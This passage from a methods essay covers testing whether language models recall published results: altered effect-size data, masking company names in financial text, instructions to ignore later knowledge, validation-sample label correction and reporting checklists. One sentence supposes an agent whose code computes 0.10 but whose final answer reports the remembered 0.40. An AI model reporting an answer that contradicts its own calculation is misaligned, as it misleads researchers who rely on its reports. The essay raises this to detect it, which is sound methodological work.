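Swapping 75 people from each group gives s = 0.375, which cuts the difference to a quarter and d to about 0.10. Every score in the file is still one a participant gave. The researcher can calculate the exact effect in the altered file, so sampling error does not affect the comparison as it does in a replication.

The title, description and variable names stay the same, because they are the cues that might prompt recall. The agent must not have access to the article or the original file, for the reasons given in the section on isolation.

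If the agent reports 0.10, its estimate followed the data. It may still have recalled the original paper's method, and a remembered figure could influence its estimate when the data are less clear. Altering the effect to 0.32 would test for that influence, since a different but defensible analysis might bring the estimate back to the published 0.40. One such result would prove little, but if estimates kept returning to the published values across many studies, recall would be the likely reason.

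If the agent reports 0.40, it probably recalled the figure, though it could have found a copy of the original file. The log should show which files the agent opened. If the agent's code printed 0.10 and its final answer was 0.40, it overrode its own calculation.

An output of 0.25 is harder to interpret. The researcher should first check whether it is an average of several runs, because half the runs may have returned 0.10 and the other half 0.40. If every run returned 0.25, the agent may be mixing the published figure with the data, or it may have chosen a legitimate analysis that gives a higher estimate. Further copies of the data, with other effects, can separate these explanations:

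| Effect in the data | Output if the agent gives equal weight to the data and the published 0.40 | Output if its analysis always gives an estimate 0.15 higher |
|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.85 |

The agent's output changes by only half as much as the data if it mixes in the published figure, but by the full amount if it merely uses a different method.

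A pull towards 0.40 could also come from a general expectation that effects are about that size. To check, the researcher can supply the same altered data with an invented title and new variable names. If the pull disappears, the original title or variable names were probably prompting recall.

This test takes an analyst's time and requires the original data. It also adds nothing to what we know about the world, because the altered effect is invented. Passing it is a reason to trust the model's estimate from the real data, but only for that study and others like it. Failing it does not always mean that the model recalled a specific answer. Ludwig and colleagues cite a finding by McCoy and others that a model could reliably calculate (9/5)x + 32 but not (7/5)x + 31. The first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so it presumably appeared far more often in the model's training data. The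 model was relying on a familiar calculation rather than recalling the result for a particular x.

### Masking names and dates

When researchers cannot change the evidence, they often hide who or what it is about. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) had GPT-3.5 classify headlines as good or bad news for a company's shares. They simulated a strategy that bought shares after good news and bet against them after bad news. They then repeated this with the company's name and best-known products replaced by "Blahblahblah".

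They expected the original headlines to earn more during the model's training period, because the model might remember what the shares did next. The masked headlines earned more:

| Headlines | Period | Original, basis points a day | Masked, basis points a day | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected from the web | Training period | 25.08 | 30.97 | 0.066 |
| Thomson Reuters | Training period | 10.74 | 13.84 | 0.017 |
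| Collected from the web | Later | 16.32 | 11.09 | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters | Later | 6.07 | 12.23 | 0.064 |

Glasserman and Lin attribute this to a "distraction effect", in which general knowledge of a company interferes with reading the headline. The model may still have recalled later events. When a headline reported that Pfizer would buy Allergan for $160 billion, GPT-3.5 called it bad news for Allergan, but called it good news when Allergan's name was masked. Allergan's shares rose 6% at first, then fell 15% when the deal collapsed six months later. The model may have recalled the collapse, which would have made its forecast for the next day worse. That would be recall, but Glasserman and Lin would count it as distraction because they reserve "look-ahead bias" for knowledge of the immediate price movement.

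Their masking was also incomplete. In one headline, the algorithm replaced "Microsoft" and "Xbox" but left "Halo Infinite", a well-known Microsoft game.

*Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies a more thorough procedure, developed by Engelberg, Manela and colleagues, to companies' earnings calls. A language model masks the identifying details, and a second model tries to name the company and the date. If the second model gets either right, the first paraphrases the text and the second tries again. The cycle runs up to three times, with more aggressive masking each time.

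Wu and colleagues compared this repeated procedure with a standard program that replaces names, numbers and dates with placeholders. After the standard program replaced about 19% of the text, GPT-4o-mini could still name the company in 66.9% of the calls. After the repeated procedure, it could do so in only 9.0%. A stronger model might have recognised more. A model that can't name the company may still remember something about it, just as a model that can't name a study may remember its result.

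Masking also removes information that a careful reader would legitimately use. An announcement of 10,000 layoffs may be a bad sign from a struggling retailer and a good one from a profitable technology firm. Hiding the company's name and the number makes the two announcements look the same.

To measure this loss, Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to predict credit-rating downgrades from 2,488 calls made after its training cutoff. The model could not have learned the outcomes, so there was no recall for masking to remove. When the model read the original text, an increase of one standard deviation in its risk score was associated with a 6.1-point higher probability of a downgrade. This fell to 4.7 points after the standard masking and 4.9 after the repeated procedure. Leaving either the numbers or the names of people and companies unmasked recovered more of the lost information than leaving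 place names unmasked.

The team also asked the model to quote its evidence for ten aspects of credit risk. They attribute about 41% of the loss to the model losing a reason or citing a different passage, and about 59% to the model reading the same passage differently.

A drop in accuracy after masking therefore doesn't show how much of the original accuracy came from recall. According to Wu and colleagues, Engelberg's team treats the drop as an upper limit on look-ahead bias, but that limit can be far too high. A better design measures the drop both before and after the cutoff. If masking lowers accuracy by five points on older texts and three on newer ones, at most about two points are likely to reflect recall, provided masking removes equally useful information in both periods.

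In Wu and colleagues' data, the original text predicted downgrades no better before the cutoff than after it, so they found little sign of recall. But their earlier period began only a year before the cutoff. Models have often learned less about the last months before their cutoff, so recall may have been weaker in that period than it would be for a call from 2015.

Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, offer another way to check whether masking has worked. Their tests use events that nobody could have predicted from the information supplied, namely election winners and risks mentioned in earnings calls. If a model still predicts them from a masked text, it has probably recognised the text or its period.

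Masking can also test whether recall changes an answer. *Discussion* (2026), a set of conference slides about Gao and colleagues' work on share prices, suggests comparing the model's forecasts with and without the company's name. If adding the name moves the forecast in the direction that the model recalls the price moving, recall probably influenced the forecast. *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions* (2026) uses a similar comparison to address a different leak, the target price in analysts' reports. It scores the reports with the company masked, the target price masked, both masked and neither masked. Masking the target price matters because that price is closely tied to the outcome that the scores should explain.

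Researchers can also replace real details with similar ones from another text, which *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) calls named entity swapping. The text stays readable, but the new name can lead the model to draw on what it knows about a different company. This is a drawback when the goal is measurement, but it helps test for recall because an answer that follows the false name can't come from the text alone.

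Some texts have no obvious identifiers to hide. Ludwig and colleagues note that it is unclear what to mask in the description of a congressional bill. Many datasets present the same problem, since an unusual set of variables may identify a study even without its title.

### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

Telling a model to ignore later information is easy, but it is a poor substitute for using a model that lacks that information. In Li and colleagues' forecasting study, the instruction closed only about half of the gap in error between older and newer questions.

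The instruction's effect varied widely by subject, closing 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of events with heavy news coverage, such as elections, is harder to suppress. If so, the instruction will work worst on famous findings, which a model is also most likely to remember. But each subject had only some of the questions, and the newer questions may have been harder in some subjects than in others.

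Asking the models to reason before answering did not solve the problem. When the prompt lacked the instruction, reasoning made forecasts worse for past events and better for events after the cutoff. Li and colleagues suggest that the models had been retrieving past outcomes directly and that reasoning interrupted this. When the prompt included the instruction, reasoning changed the results very little. They recommend against testing forecasters on past events in this way.

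### Correcting labels with a validation sample

When a model labels texts, the researcher can estimate its errors by having people label a small random sample, called a validation sample. For an average, the correction that Ludwig and colleagues recommend is

corrected mean = mean of the model's labels on all texts + mean of (human label − model label) on the sample.

Suppose a model labels 34% of 5,000 speeches as populist. Trained coders read 200 chosen at random and find that the model wrongly labelled 22 as populist and missed six that were. The mean difference between the coders' labels and the model's is (6 − 22)/200 = −0.08, so the corrected share is 0.34 − 0.08 = 0.26, or 26%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. The coders' 200 labels alone would give 27%, with a margin of about six points. A more accurate model would narrow the margin further.

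Comparing groups requires more than an average correction, because the model may overstate populism more in one party's speeches than in another's. The researcher also uses the sample to estimate how the model's errors differ between the parties, and subtracts that difference from the gap in the model's estimates.

Ludwig and colleagues tested the correction on congressional bills that people had already sorted by topic. They repeatedly drew 5,000 bills and used the human labels for 250 of them. Estimates based only on the models' labels were often badly biased, while the corrected ones were close to the truth on average. The corrected estimates were also more accurate than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. Results were similar with as few as 125 labels.

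The human labels for these bills were public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. That would not have biased the correction, because the 250 bills were a random sample of the 5,000 and the models would have recalled about the same share of labels in both. But it would have made the models more accurate on these bills than on new ones, so a researcher with new bills might gain less precision.

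Memorised labels cause bias when they are more common in the validation sample than in the other texts. Suppose the coders published their 200 labels years ago, and the model memorised half of them but has seen no labels for the other speeches. On the sample, it makes only about 11 false identifications and three misses. The mean difference shrinks to −0.04, and the corrected share becomes 0.30 instead of 0.26. The margin of error falls to about 3.6 points, so the researcher would report a range of 26.4% to 33.6%, which excludes the right answer. If the model had memorised all 200 labels, the correction would be zero and the researcher would report 34% with apparently perfect accuracy.

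If the model recalls a share m of the validation labels, that share of its average error goes undetected. With m = 0.5 and an average error of eight points, four points remain uncorrected.

The researcher should draw a new random sample from all 5,000 speeches and have people label it. Relabeling the same 200 speeches would not help much, because new coders would mostly agree with the published labels that the model remembers. In a new random sample, any speeches whose labels the model remembers will appear about as often as they do in the whole collection, so the correction will be right on average.

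A valid correction can still leave a study with little power to detect real effects. Baumann and colleagues compared 21 ways of using human labels. With 100 human labels alone, about 10% of tests found an effect that did not exist. Adding uncorrected model labels raised that to 30% to 40%. Statistical corrections reduced false positives to the intended level, but they also increased the share of real effects that tests missed, by up to 60 percentage points. A researcher who expects a small effect may therefore need many more than 100 or 200 human labels.

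The method also needs a trusted human answer. People can label a speech in minutes, but an effect size requires a new human reanalysis, and the analysts in Multi100 often disagreed about what the data showed.

### What to report

Readers can judge the risk of recall only if they know what the model could have learned and when. GUIDE-LLM, the most widely backed checklist for behavioural research, does not require most of that information. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues introduced it in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, July 2026). Experts chose its 14 items in two rounds of voting. An item about the risk of training leakage became optional because it received 56.2% of the 80 votes in the second round, short of the required two-thirds.

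The experts seem to have thought leakage mattered. In the first round, about 68% of those with an opinion favoured including the item. Several later told the organisers informally that they had voted against valuable items that did not apply to every study. Leakage matters a great deal when a study compares a model's answer with a published one, but little when the model only helps to write survey questions.

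The table lists what a study of the second kind should report, using an invented study of 120 published effects as an example:

| What to report | Example | Does *GUIDE-LLM* ask for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and date of use | Version identifier, used in March 2026 | Yes |
| Training cutoff and release date | July 2025 and October 2025 | No |
| Date each result first became public | 90 before the cutoff, 30 after release | No |
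| What the model could see | Data and title, no article, no web search, no memory of earlier sessions | Partly (web search, tools and memory) |
| Wording and results of recall probes | Full prompt, with counts of correct, wrong and "unknown" answers | Partly (exact prompts, and leakage as an optional item) |
| Results split by likely exposure | 36 of 90 matched before the cutoff, 7 of 30 after release | No |

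The wording of a probe matters because telling the model not to guess can hide vague memories, as it may have done with the 180 reanalysed studies. Gao and colleagues print their probe's wording in full. Separate counts of wrong answers and of questions the model declined to answer matter too, because "failed to recall" could mean either.

The difference between split results needs a margin of error. In the example, the match rate falls 17 points, from 40% to 23%, but the margin of error is about 18 points, so chance could explain the drop. Calling the drop strong evidence of recall would be misleading, but so would reporting only that it was "not significant", because a 30-point increase from recall in the match rate on the older studies is also within the margin of error.

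Researchers should also report what they tried and discarded. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025), which proposes standards for political science, asks researchers to summarize the other models, prompts and settings they tried. Baumann and colleagues recommend preregistering these choices. Without such a record, a researcher could try several recall probes and report only the one that found no sign of recall.

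Other checklists go further in some respects. According to *ELEVATE-GenAI* (2025), the TRIPOD-LLM checklist for health care has 19 main items and 50 sub-items, including a description of the training data. Researchers will find it hard to describe that data for a commercial model whose developer keeps it secret, but they can still give the model's training cutoff and the dates of the published results. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) marks some items as applying only to certain kinds of study, such as those that use agents. GUIDE-LLM could likewise require the leakage item whenever a study compares a model's answers with published ones.
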